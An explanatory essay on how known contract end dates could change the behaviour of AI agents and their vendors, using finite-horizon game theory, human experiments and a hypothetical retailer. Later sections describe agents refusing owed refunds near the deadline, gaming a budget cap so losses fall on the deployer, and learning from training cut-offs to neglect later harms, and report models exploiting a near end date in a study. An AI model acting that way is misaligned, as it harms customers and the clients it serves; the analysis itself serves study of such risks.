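# AI agents under contracts with end dates: incentives, behaviour near the deadline, and monitoring

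## Contracts, end dates and the parties involved

An AI agent is a language model or other AI system that takes actions over many steps, such as sending offers, setting prices or granting refunds. Firms now buy such agents as a service, often under contracts with an end date that both sides know when they sign. Economic theory has long predicted that a party that gains nothing after a known date may stop cooperating, put in less effort or exploit the other side's trust as the date approaches. An end-of-contract effect is a change in behaviour caused by the approach of a known end date. Changes caused by the season, the workload or a software update do not count, even if they happen in the same week.

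Economists developed the prediction for people and firms. Whether it applies to the company that sells an AI agent is a separate question from whether it applies to the agent itself, which has no bank account and may not know the date. The evidence also varies in strength, because two language models playing a game in a laboratory differ greatly from a deployed service with real customers.

### A retailer and a twelve-month contract

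A hypothetical retailer of clothes and household goods hires an AI service from 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2027. The AI agent answers customers' complaints, can grant refunds, sets prices in the online shop and bargains with suppliers over new stock. The vendor is the company that sells and operates the service, and the client is the retailer, on whose behalf the agent acts. Everyone involved knows the end date. The shop will keep trading after the contract ends, whether with a renewed contract, another vendor or human staff.

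The effect of an end date is hard to isolate when the contract ends in January. Customers return Christmas presents and shops discount winter stock then, so refunds and prices would change in the last four weeks even if the contract ran for another ten years.

### What such agents do and how firms pay for them

Complaints are the best documented of the retailer's three jobs. SiliconANGLE's *Salesforce launches Help Agent to simplify AI customer service deployment* (2026) reports that Salesforce, a large seller of business software, launched a ready-made service agent called Help Agent on 25 June 2026. The agent answers questions and manages cases, and clients can add order handling and appointments. Salesforce says the agents on its own help site have handled 4.3 million inquiries and resolved 70 per cent of them. A Salesforce survey of 6,500 service workers in 40 countries, covered in Exame's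 *Inteligência artificial pode aliviar uma velha dor de cabeça dos brasileiros* (2026), put the share of cases that AI resolved at 30 per cent in 2025 and projected half by 2027. The highest figure, "up to 90%", is a maximum and comes from the headline of Tutova's *Zendesk CEO says AI is already doing up to 90%* (2026). All these figures come from companies that sell customer service software.

Most of this work is short conversations, but some now runs much longer. Sierra, a vendor of customer service agents, launched Horizon in July 2026. According to the investor research site Sacra, Horizon's agents make calls and send follow-up texts over weeks or months, for instance to refinance a loan or sell insurance.

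There is less evidence on pricing and bargaining. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites real-world evidence on algorithmic pricing from German petrol stations, which began adopting it in 2017. Those algorithms are not language models that also write to suppliers. For bargaining between AI agents, the paper cites experiments.

Vendors charge for AI agents in several ways. CXM's *Salesforce Unveils Help Agent With Outcome-Based Pricing* lists four that Salesforce offers side by side: per resolved case, per conversation, per action and per user. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity*, also expect subscriptions combined with a fee per token (a fragment of text that a language model reads or writes). Each method rewards something slightly different. Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to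 Succeed* that, under per-token billing, a longer answer brings in more money whether or not the client needed the extra length.

How well payment per resolved case works depends largely on what counts as resolved. Fin, a service agent that Salesforce has agreed to buy, costs $49 a month including 50 resolutions, and $0.99 for each further one. (A month with 100 resolutions should therefore cost $98.50, though the company's example gives $99.50.) Fin counts a conversation as resolved when the customer confirms that the answer helped, or when the customer receives an answer, asks for nothing more and stays silent for 24 hours. The client therefore pays $0.99 for a customer who gives up in frustration, unless the software detects the frustration and passes the case to a person. If the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, Fin deducts the charge, even in a later billing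 period.

Salesforce promises no charge when a customer asks for a human or "walks away unhappy", but later in the same announcement it narrows the condition to a customer who gives negative feedback, which many unhappy customers don't do. A commentator in CX Network's *Salesforce launches pay-per-resolution agent* warned that clients would soon learn the difference between "resolved" and "valuable".

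The value of some outcomes that vendors charge for also takes time to become clear. Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* lists saved cancellations, where the agent persuades a customer not to leave. If the retailer paid for these under its contract, the vendor would immediately earn a fee for a customer saved on 28 January, but the retailer wouldn't know until spring whether that customer had stayed.

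### Hidden actions, hidden information and continuation value

In economics, the principal delegates a task and the agent carries it out. Computing uses "agent" differently, to mean the software. In the retailer's contract, the vendor is an economic agent because it takes on a task for money. The AI agent is the system the vendor uses to perform that task.

The retailer faces two problems because it cannot see everything. The first is moral hazard, the incentive to do less or take more risk when one's actions are hidden and others bear the consequences. For example, a closed complaint looks the same in the monthly report whether the AI agent studied the order history or dismissed the customer. The second is hidden information, meaning what the retailer does not know before it signs, above all how good the service is. This leads to what economists call adverse selection, in which a buyer who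 cannot tell good service from bad will not pay the full price of good service.

Zhang and colleagues put both problems into one small model. A job yields an output *Z*, which depends on the agent's ability, its effort and luck. The client observes *Z* but not ability or effort, so the payment, *p*(*Z*), can depend only on *Z*. If the effort costs the agent *c*, the agent earns *p*(*Z*) − *c* and the client keeps *Z* − *p*(*Z*). The agent would rather skip any effort that costs more than it adds to the expected payment.

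The prospect of the next job restrains the agent. When Zhang and colleagues extend the model over time, each period's results enter a history that later clients can consult, and a good history raises what those clients will pay. The agent maximises the sum of its profits over infinitely many future periods, giving less weight to distant ones, whereas the retailer's contract ends at month twelve.

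Continuation value is what a party expects to gain later if the relationship goes on. If the vendor makes a profit of $5,000 a month from the retailer, then, ignoring discounting, its continuation value is $15,000 at the end of October, when three months remain, $5,000 at the end of December and zero on 31 January. A 50 per cent chance of renewal for another year on the same terms would add $30,000 at each of those dates, twice what the last three months are worth. The vendor's horizon, the span of future time it considers in a decision, may therefore extend well past the contract's end date. If it does not, the zero value at the end can also affect earlier months through backward induction, which means solving a problem of fixed length by finding the best last move first and working back to the start.

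### Whose end date?

The retailer's contract has one closing date, but the parties around it look ahead to different ones.

| Party | What it can gain or lose | End date most likely to matter |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent | No pay; it pursues whatever objective its training and instructions have given it | The end of the conversation or task, unless the objective reaches further |
| Vendor | Fees, renewal, its name with other clients | 31 January 2027, or later if renewal is likely |
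| Developer of the underlying model | Model fees from many vendors | The retirement of the model, or the end of the supply contract with the vendor |
| Client (the retailer) | Sales, stock, customers' goodwill | None in sight |
| Customers | Refunds, goods that work | The end of a return period or guarantee |
| Suppliers | Orders, prompt payment | The end of the season or of a supply agreement |

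The vendor and the developer may be the same company. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish firms that train their own models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, from firms that adapt other companies' models for particular uses, such as Sierra, Decagon and Harvey. A vendor that relies on another company's model is subject to an upstream end date that the retailer may not know about.

The AI agent differs from the other parties in the table. Shahidi and colleagues note that software gets no satisfaction from being paid, so the end of the fees is no loss to it. It is harder to say what the agent does pursue. Hadfield and Koh compare the designer's reward, the score that training pushes a system to raise, to an incomplete contract. The designer cannot write down every case in advance, and the trained system may optimise for something nobody specified. An end date can affect such a system only through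 its training, its instructions or the information available to it.

The mismatch of dates affects customers and suppliers who did not sign the AI contract. A customer who buys a kettle on 20 January with thirty days to return it can do so until 19 February, nineteen days after the AI agent that sold it has stopped working for the shop. A supplier that accepts a lower price now in exchange for a large order in March is relying on a promise that someone other than the agent will have to keep.

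### Four kinds of ending

**Contract expiry** ends the vendor's fees and most of its duties. The economic prediction is about this kind of ending, but the date can change, and a party that thinks it may slip still has something to gain from good behaviour. OpenAI supplied models to Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX bought in 2026. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), dated 28 August, gave notice that the company would wind down the contract and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. OpenAI then extended access past that date, and in December the two companies announced a new agreement that kept the models available, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

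**The end of a session** comes when a conversation or task closes. The retailer's AI agent ends thousands of sessions a year, spread evenly across the months. If it carries no memory from one complaint to the next, and nothing in its objective depends on the customer coming back, then every complaint is in effect its last. Any resulting carelessness would appear all year round, whereas an end-of-contract effect would appear near the deadline. When an agent works on one case for months, the session and the contract may end at about the same time.

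**The end of a scored test** is when a developer or vendor stops the test and computes the result. Before launch, the vendor might run the AI agent through a simulated month of trading and score it on the cash in hand on day 30, so refund claims due on day 31 would not count. If the vendor also used that score for training, the agent could learn to neglect whatever comes after the last day, and could keep doing so in a real shop, where business continues after day 30.

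**Replacing the model** changes the system that does the work while the contract continues. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released Claude model, and requests to the model fail after the retirement date. A vendor that had built the retailer's service on Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have received notice on 30 September 2026 and lost the model on 30 November, two months before the contract closed. For Claude Opus 4.5, notice came on 23 November and the retirement date is 22 January 2027. Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service set their own schedules for the Claude models they offer, so the date depends partly on where the vendor buys.

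Long contracts will regularly end after the period for which a model is assured to be available. In early December 2026, the latest date in Anthropic's retirement schedule was "not sooner than" 9 November 2027, for its newest models. A twelve-month contract signed that week would end after every date in the schedule, although a model may well stay available beyond its earliest retirement date.

The Opus 4.5 case also shows how easily two endings can be confused. The new model would take over nine days before the retailer's contract expired. If the AI agent began to refuse more refunds in those nine days, the cause could be the contract's end date, the new model or the post-Christmas rush.

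### Legitimate and harmful changes

Some of an AI agent's behaviour ought to change as its contract runs out. Winter coats should get cheaper in late January. The agent would also help the retailer if it stopped opening six-month negotiations with suppliers, or wrote up its unfinished complaints for whoever takes over. It would do harm if it refused refunds to customers who are entitled to them, closed complaints without solving them, or won a discount by promising a spring order that nobody intends to place.

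A workable test is whether the retailer would approve of the change if it could see all the effects, including the costs that arrive in February. Approval is not quite enough, because a retailer short of cash might be glad if the agent refused some refunds that customers are owed. A change is harmful if it breaks a duty to the client or deprives customers or suppliers of something the retailer owes them.

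Whether an AI agent should discount stock before its contract ends depends on what the unsold stock will be worth afterwards. Suppose that in mid-January the shop holds 400 winter coats and 400 plain white shirts. A coat kept until next winter is worth $22 after storage, so selling it now for $25 makes sense. A shirt will sell for $20 in February, so if the agent cuts shirts to $12 to clear them by 31 January, the retailer loses $8 on each, or $3,200 in all. The coats and shirts differ in terminal value, which is the worth or cost assigned to whatever is left when the horizon ends, such as stock, debts and customer goodwill. Treating leftover shirts as worthless would be right if the shop were closing down, but here only the software contract is ending.

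The vendor's effort is harder to classify. A vendor that expects no renewal has little reason to keep improving the service in December, and the retailer might accept that in return for a lower fee. If the fee stays the same and the retailer believes the work is continuing, the vendor's reduced effort is a clear case of moral hazard.

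## Why a known last period changes incentives

Economists usually study final dates with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Suppose the retailer places ten monthly orders with a supplier. The supplier cooperates by shipping good products and defects by shipping flawed ones. The retailer cooperates by paying on time and defects by inventing a reason to withhold part of the price. If both cooperate in a month, each earns 3 points, and if both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0.

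### Ten rounds, worked backwards

The analysis starts with round ten. If the supplier ships sound goods, the retailer earns 5 by withholding payment and 3 by paying. If the supplier ships seconds, the retailer earns 1 by withholding and 0 by paying. The retailer therefore earns more by defecting, whatever the supplier does. The supplier faces the same payoffs, so both defect.

Both players will defect in round ten whatever happened earlier, so cooperating in round nine can't lead to cooperation in round ten. The payoffs in round nine are the same as before: defecting still earns 5 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Both therefore defect in round nine too. The same argument applies to round eight, and so on back to round one. Each player finishes with 10 points, whereas ten rounds of mutual cooperation would have given each 30.

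A public record of everyone's conduct does not solve this problem on its own. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game in which players give up some of their own payoff to help partners they will never meet again. If everyone knows which round is the last, self-interested players never help, even when everyone can see all past actions. A vendor's record matters in practice because the market for AI services continues after the retailer's contract ends.

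Backward induction requires more of the players the further back it goes. In round ten, each player only compares four numbers. In round nine, each must be sure that the other will defect in round ten, and in round one each relies on nine such steps. Both must also know the number of rounds, know that the other knows it, and so on without limit, a condition economists call common knowledge. According to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible again.

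### An ending nobody can date

Now suppose that after each round the game continues with probability δ and stops otherwise. Both players follow a rule of permanent punishment: they cooperate until somebody defects, and then defect for as long as the game lasts. A player who keeps cooperating expects to earn

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A player who defects now earns 5 once and 1 in every later round:

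5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that cooperation pays at least as well when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, which means

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

A game with δ = 0.5 lasts two rounds on average. Cooperation can therefore hold in a game that will probably end very soon, even though it can unravel in one that is certain to last ten rounds. At δ = 0.9, where the average is ten rounds, cooperating is worth 30 points and defecting is worth 14.

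Above the threshold, cooperation is possible but not assured, because two players who expect each other to defect will still defect. If each thinks the other is equally likely to follow the punishment rule or to always defect, δ has to reach 0.6 before cooperating has the higher expected payoff.

Pedro Dal Bó ran a 2005 experiment that compared games of fixed length with randomly ending games of the same average length. First-round cooperation was much higher when the ending was random, according to the review in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017). *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2026) found that some people do try to guess when a random ending will come.

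Removing the known last period does not always sustain cooperation. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) describes a game with no last round in which the continuation probability falls over time towards 0.5. Mutual cooperation pays 2 and mutual defection pays 0. If a lone defector earns 5, cooperation needs a continuation probability of at least (5 − 2)/5 = 0.6. The probability eventually drops below that, so cooperation fails from the start. If a lone defector earns 4, the threshold is 0.5, and cooperation can survive because the probability stays above it.

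Many service contracts have a fixed end date and some chance of renewal. Suppose the parties will play another ten rounds with probability *r*, and that if a player defects before renewal, the other always defects afterwards. Defecting in round ten gains 2 points now and, with probability *r*, loses 20 later (30 from cooperation less 10 from mutual defection). A 10 per cent chance of renewal is enough to deter it, as long as the renewed contract might itself be renewed.

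### One doubt about the other player

Backward induction requires each player to be certain that the other will defect at the end. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) relaxed this assumption slightly in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*. In their model, one player (here the retailer) believes that the other (the supplier) is probably an ordinary self-interested player, but has a small chance of being committed to tit-for-tat. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move.

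Early in a long game, a self-interested supplier imitates a tit-for-tat player. If it defects while the retailer is cooperating, it reveals its type, since a tit-for-tat player would not have done that. Both players then know that they are in the original game, and both defect until the end. If the supplier instead acts as a tit-for-tat player would, the retailer cannot tell the difference and has a reason to keep cooperating. The retailer may cooperate even if it suspects the imitation, because both earn more that way.

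A rough calculation shows that over ten rounds, even a small chance that the supplier will follow the permanent punishment rule can make it worthwhile for the retailer to follow it too. Suppose the retailer believes that the supplier will either follow the rule or defect in every round, and is choosing between the same two plans. Following the rule earns the retailer 30 points against a supplier that also follows it and 9 against one that always defects. Defecting throughout earns 14 and 10. The two plans are equally good when the probability that the supplier follows the rule is 1 in 17, or about 6 per cent. This break-even probability is 20 per cent in a game of four rounds and 100 per cent in a game of two.

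Doubt doesn't remove the temptation to defect in the last round. Against a supplier who is certain to punish defection, the retailer's best plan is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, for 32 points. Cooperating in all ten rounds earns 30, and so does defecting from round nine onward. Duffy and colleagues point out that known and random endings differ most here, because with a constant chance of continuing, a player who was right to cooperate in the first round never has a reason to switch.

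Reputation theory predicts long cooperation and a late collapse, because a good reputation is worth less when fewer rounds remain. Kreps and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the number of rounds in which anyone defects. The limit depends on the payoffs and the players' initial uncertainty about each other, but not on the length of the game. If that carries over to contracts, a five-year contract need not have a longer period of defection at the end than a two-year one.

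They acknowledge that their limits are loose. With the payoffs used here and a doubt of 10 per cent, the proof guarantees that the self-interested player imitates tit-for-tat only while more than 62 rounds remain. The guarantee doesn't cover a ten-round game, although cooperation may well occur there.

What the doubt is about also matters. A supplier that cooperated whatever happened would give the retailer no reason to cooperate. Kreps and colleagues show that both players defect throughout if the retailer is unsure whether the supplier enjoys mutual cooperation but everyone knows that the retailer does not. This kind of doubt can support cooperation only if each player has it about the other, and even then it may not.

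### A threat that survives to the last round

Unravelling can stop even when neither player has any doubts about the other. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium (a pair of choices from which neither player would gain by departing alone) is mutual defection, so players defect in the last round however they behaved earlier. In *Finitely Repeated Games*, Benoit and Krishna (1985) studied finite games in which a single round can have several equilibria, so play in the last round can depend on earlier conduct.

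Suppose the retailer and the supplier each have a third choice, which is to call in lawyers. If both do so, each loses 2 points. If only one does, that player earns 0 and the other loses 3. Mutual litigation is a second equilibrium because a side that dismissed its lawyers alone would lose 3 points instead of 2.

The players can now follow a plan that neither gains by breaking. They cooperate for nine rounds and defect in round ten, when each earns 1 point. If either breaks the plan, both litigate in every remaining round. A player who defects in round nine gains 2 points in that round but loses 3 in round ten, scoring −2 instead of 1. Defecting earlier loses more. Each player collects 28 of a possible 30 points, even though both know which round is last and neither is mistaken about the other's motives.

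Benoît and Krishna proved the general result that, under weak conditions and with enough rounds, players can come close to any feasible average payoff that gives each of them at least what they could secure against a hostile opponent. Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, later worked out exactly when this holds. In their 1998 synthesis, Benoît and Krishna argue that the length of the game matters less than whether its final stage leaves room for a severe enough threat. They treat reputation as another way of creating such a threat.

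### Experiments with people

In *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames*, Selten and Stoecker (1986) had 35 economics and business students at the University of Bielefeld play 25 games of ten rounds each. The students faced a new anonymous opponent in each game, sat in separate rooms and gave their decisions by intercom. In each round, both players earned 60 pfennigs if they cooperated and 10 if they defected. If only one defected, that player earned 145 and the other lost 50.

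The students first learned to cooperate and only later discovered the advantage of defecting near the end. In the last five games, 96 per cent of pairs cooperated for at least the first four rounds and, once either player had defected, both defected until the end. The average round in which players intended to defect fell from 9.2 in the thirteenth game to 7.4 in the twenty-fifth. Some of these figures rely on estimates, because a player whose opponent defects first never reveals when they planned to defect. By the end, the averages of the six groups of players ranged from 5.5 to 9.0. Selten and Stoecker left open whether cooperation would eventually disappear.

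They also saw a difficulty for the reputation model. Its fully rational players would cooperate early and defect late in every game, including the first, but the students had to learn to do so.

Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the model more directly by varying the chance that a player's opponent was a computer playing tit-for-tat. Cooperation was highest when that chance was 50 per cent, which is consistent with the model. But as players gained experience in the ten-round games, their first defection came later, moving from before round two on average to after round five, whereas Selten and Stoecker had found that it came earlier with experience.

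To explain the conflict, Embrey and colleagues reanalysed five earlier experiments with 340 subjects and ran a new one with undergraduates at New York University, who played 20 or 30 games of either four or eight rounds. In both versions of the game, each player earned 51 for mutual cooperation and 39 for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector earned 63 and the cooperator 22 in the easy version, and 87 and 5 in the difficult version. The table gives results from the sixteenth game onwards. Its third column is calculated in the same way as the 1 in 17 above, so a lower figure means cooperation is less risky.

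| Version | Rounds | Probability of a cooperative partner needed | Cooperation in first round | Cooperation in last round | Average round of first defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult | 4 | 100% | 19.5% | 3.2% | 1.3 |
| Difficult | 8 | 41% | 57.1% | 4.0% | 3.1 |
| Easy | 4 | 41% | 45.2% | 3.8% | 1.7 |
| Easy | 8 | 19% | 88.2% | 3.0% | 5.3 |

Backward induction predicts behaviour well in the last round but badly in the first. Almost nobody cooperated in the last round of any version of the game, but first-round cooperation ranged from about 20 to 88 per cent depending on the version.

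Embrey and colleagues chose the payoffs so that cooperating would be equally risky in the difficult eight-round game and the easy four-round game. First-round cooperation rates in the two games did not differ significantly over the whole experiment. This is evidence against the common explanation that people cooperate in longer games because they can't think through so many steps. Longer games seem to encourage cooperation mainly because there is more to gain from it.

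The earlier studies conflicted because two kinds of learning have opposite effects on when players first defect. Beginners switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice, most settle on a plan to cooperate until a chosen round, or until the other player defects, and to defect from then on. This makes early defections rarer, so the average first defection moves later. But the best reply to someone who will defect in round seven is to defect in round six, so players who have settled on such plans gradually choose earlier rounds. In the easy eight-round game, the most common round for a first defection, excluding round one, moved about one round earlier for every ten games played.

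Defection can take a very long time to spread to earlier rounds. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each player and simulated much longer play. After 1,000 games, first-round cooperation was still above 80 per cent in the easy eight-round game, but it had soon fallen below 10 per cent in the other three versions. Real players also kept cooperating in a 2017 study by Mao and colleagues, where 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. Defection moved to earlier rounds at first, but cooperation had mostly stabilised by the end of the first week. About 40 per cent of the players never defected first, even when this cost them money.

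Players generally anticipate the end of a game. Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel, in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, asked subjects what they thought the other player would do. The subjects were mostly right, and they expected play to develop differently in games with and without a fixed length. But reputation explains only part of this behaviour. In another experiment that Embrey and colleagues review, Cox and co-workers showed players how their opponents had behaved in an earlier game. This should have reduced the doubt about opponents on which the reputation model depends, yet cooperation increased.

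Firms gain experience of endings much more slowly than these students did. A retailer that signs one twelve-month contract at a time would need thirty years to see as many endings as a New York student saw in an hour and a half, while a vendor with a hundred clients could see that many in a few months. If late defection is learned from experience, the vendor will learn it before the retailer does.

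### Executives and governors near the end of their terms

A company's research spending lowers this year's profit and pays off later, often under the next chief executive. Patricia Dechow and Richard Sloan reported in 1991 that chief executives of firms with substantial research programmes spent less on research in their final years in office. The cuts were smaller where the executive held more of the company's stock and so would still gain from some of the later profit.

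Kevin Murphy and Jerold Zimmerman questioned this kind of explanation in 1993. They attributed most of the changes in research spending around chief executives' departures to poor performance, which often leads companies to replace the executive and also reduces research budgets. In 2004 Shijun Cheng found that boards tied chief executives' stock option grants more closely to research spending as retirement approached. Researchers may therefore find no cut in spending because boards anticipated one and paid executives to prevent it.

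Term limits offer a cleaner end date because the law sets it in advance. In a 1995 paper, Timothy Besley and Anne Case compared American governors from 1950 to 1986 who could run again with those who could not. They found that taxes and spending rose when a term limit barred a Democratic governor from running again, but they did not find the same response among Republicans.

A simple comparison of first-term and final-term governors would understate the effect of the end date. Final-term governors have lost the incentive of re-election, but they have often already won it once, so they tend to be more experienced and perhaps more able than newcomers. In 2011 James Alt, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Shanna Rose used differences between states' term limits to separate these influences. Among governors who had served equally long, states had higher economic growth and lower taxes, spending and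 borrowing costs under those who could run again. Experience had a similar benefit.

I would put more weight on the evidence from governors than on the evidence from chief executives, because chief executives' departure dates often result from the same performance being studied.

### What must hold before this applies to software

The vendor is a firm, so the theory fits it about as well as it fits any other supplier. The theory predicts worse work near the end of the contract only if the vendor saves or earns something by it, knows the end date, and expects to gain little afterwards from this client or from others who might hear about it. The last condition will often fail when the contract can be renewed.

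An end-of-contract effect also requires that the client can see poor work well enough to punish it while the contract runs. If the retailer can't, the vendor risks no punishment in any month, and the temptation to do poor work is as strong in March as in January.

The AI agent itself must also meet three conditions. Defecting must serve its objective better than cooperating does. The objective must count results up to the end date but not after it, which rules out an agent that weighs only the current conversation. Finally, the agent must have access to the date.

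Finally, the agent must either reason back from the last round or have learned late defection in training. Zhu and colleagues found that language models built for reasoning followed such incentives more closely than chat models. Selection among many agents could produce the same result without any reasoning, though perhaps not quickly. *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Nachbar, 1989) reports simulations in which defectors eventually wiped out cooperation, but partial cooperation could flourish for long periods first.

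For cooperation to unravel all the way back to the first month, each side must also be certain that the other is self-interested and will reason the same way, and neither can have a threat left for the final round. People who deal with an AI agent can rarely be that certain about it. They have a reason to cooperate until late in the contract if they think it might retaliate against bad conduct, but they can exploit it from the first day if they think it will stay helpful whatever they do.

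## How an end date enters an AI agent's decisions

The end of the retailer's contract can affect an unpaid AI agent's behaviour only if the agent's instructions, training or available information make its choices depend on the date.

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) gives a simple test for whether an end date enters an agent's decisions. An agent that always picks the best action will act the same way in two situations unless they differ in what it can do, what the results are worth to it, or what it believes. Suppose the vendor adds the sentence "this contract ends on 31 January" to the agent's instructions and changes nothing else. If the agent's objective is to satisfy each customer that day, the sentence doesn't change which reply is best. Any change in behaviour would come from how the model reacts to the words.

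### An instruction to maximise a result by a date

The most direct route is an instruction to make as much money as possible by 31 January. If *r*ₜ is the profit on day *t* and *T* is the last day that counts, the agent's objective is

U = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T.

This sum excludes everything that happens after day *T*. Suppose that on 30 January a customer asks for a $4 refund on a faulty mug. Refusing saves the shop $4 before *T*, but the customer stops buying there, which costs the shop $20 in lost profit after *T*. Refusing therefore loses the shop $16 overall, but it appears as a $4 gain in the agent's sum.

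A terminal value brings the missing cost back. The objective becomes

U = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T + V(s_T),

where *s*_T is the state of the business when day *T* closes and *V* puts a price on that state. Refusing the refund lowers *V* by $20, so the total is −$16 again and the agent pays. The estimate can be rough, because any figure above $4 leads to the right decision in this case. It can also be too generous. If *V* rewards the agent with $20 for every customer who leaves happy, the agent gains by paying $4 refunds to people who are not owed them.

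An agent can behave well for months and then misbehave near the end date without any change in its objective. Suppose the $20 loss arrives gradually, at $2 a week for ten weeks after the refusal. With ten or more weeks left, the agent counts the whole loss and scores refusal at −$16. With five weeks left the score is −$6, and with one week left it is +$2. The agent would pay refunds until the middle of January and then start refusing them.

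An agent that only gives less weight to later results would not change in this way. If each week of delay reduces a result's weight by a fifth, a $20 loss eight weeks away counts as $3.36. This is less than the $4 saved by refusing the refund, so the agent refuses it as readily in June as in January. Short-sightedness alone therefore does harm throughout the year, and only a fixed end date makes the agent act differently in the last weeks.

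The formula describes an agent that takes its instruction literally, as a sum to maximise. A language model may not behave this way. It may infer that the owner of a shop that stays open in February wants customers to come back, or it may refuse to cheat anyone even when cheating is profitable. Only experiments can show how closely a given model resembles a literal optimiser.

### Losses that fall on someone else

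An agent can also ignore part of a loss that arrives before the end date, if the loss is larger than the agent can be made to bear. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) analyses an agent that adds up rewards until time *T* and holds a budget *b*. Gains raise the budget and losses lower it, but it cannot fall below zero, and at zero the agent has to stop. If the agent has 10 left, a loss of 100 therefore counts as a loss of only 10, and the person or firm that deployed the agent bears the other 90. In general, the agent counts a reward *R* as max(−*b*, *R*).

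The main example is an assistant whose budget is the patience of the person it is helping. A satisfied person adds 10 points to the budget, a neutral person adds 1, a dissatisfied person subtracts 20 and a very dissatisfied person subtracts 100. The last column of the table applies when 10 points of patience and one round remain.

| Answer | Possible results | Expected reward | Expected reward as the agent counts it |
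|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The agent chooses the very detailed answer, the only one that risks the loss of 100. With many rounds to go, it prefers the safe request for more detail when patience is low, because running out of patience would also forfeit everything it could still earn. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove more generally that a low budget makes a rational agent take risks when the end is near and avoid them when the end is far off. With a large enough budget, the agent picks the action with the highest expected reward. In their example, the agent stops choosing the risky answer only when the horizon grows to between 100 and 200 rounds.

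The retailer could create these conditions by accident. An agent that has spent nearly all its purchasing budget by the last week of January might gamble on a doubtful supplier, because the retailer would pay for any overrun.

A bigger penalty does not help. If the retailer raised the loss for a very dissatisfied customer from 100 to 1,000, the agent would still count it as 10, and the very detailed answer would still score 9. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that the client has to replace the penalty with a reward for some result that the harmful action cannot produce. More points for a satisfied customer would not work, since the very detailed answer also satisfies customers 95 per cent of the time. An extra reward of more than 8 points for a neutral customer would make the request for detail the best choice, but the assistant would then be rather unhelpful. This limit applies to a client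 that can reward results but cannot see or forbid the action.

Counting the unpaid debt as a negative terminal value would also solve the problem in this example. The very detailed answer's value would fall back to 4.5, below that of the moderate one. But the agent would then have to optimise for the debt as well, which the limited liability model assumes it doesn't do.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also tested the idea on language models. Each model started a game with $1 and had a choice of two coins. The silver coin always paid $1. The gold coin won or lost $10 with equal probability, and a player who ran out of money had to stop. The researchers prompted the model to maximise its expected returns.

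In a three-round game, starting with gold is better on average than starting with silver, because a player with $1 can lose only $1. Starting with gold leaves about $6.88 on average, compared with $6.50 for silver. In a ten-round game, choosing silver every time guarantees $11, while starting with gold leaves about $10 on average. Three reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3, chose gold for the three-round game and silver for the ten-round game. Gemini 2.5 Pro worked backwards from the last round in its answer. Two models without extended reasoning, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose silver for both games. The reasoning models also chose silver for both when prompted to think as little as possible.

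This comes close to an end-date test, which gives an AI agent the same case several times and changes only the stated end date. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call the results qualitative and claim no statistical significance. The prompt also spelled out the objective and the rule that hid the debt. The result is therefore evidence that some models can exploit a near end date when asked to maximise an objective, but it is little evidence of what they would do in a shop without that instruction.

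### Training that stops at a fixed step

An end date can shape an agent's habits even if no instruction mentions one. In reinforcement learning, a model acts, receives a score for the results and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. Each training episode must end, often after a fixed number of steps.

The vendor described earlier trains its agent in simulated months of 30 days. Refusing a refund saves $4 at once and costs $20 five days later. The score includes both amounts if the agent refuses on days 1 to 25, but only the saving if it refuses on days 26 to 30, because the $20 cost then falls after the month ends.

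If the agent can see the day number, it can learn to pay refunds until day 25 and refuse them afterwards. If it cannot, it needs one policy for all 30 days. Refusing then scores an average of 4 − 20 × 25/30, or about −$12.67, so the agent learns to pay. But if the $20 cost takes 27 days to arrive, the score includes it only for refusals on the first three days. The average becomes 4 − 20 × 3/30 = +$2, so the agent learns to refuse refunds all month, and the cut-off causes harm without changing the agent's behaviour near the end.

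It is hard to predict how such a habit would carry over to a real contract. An agent that learned to refuse refunds from day 26 might do so at the end of every calendar month, at the end of the contract, or only in the simulator.

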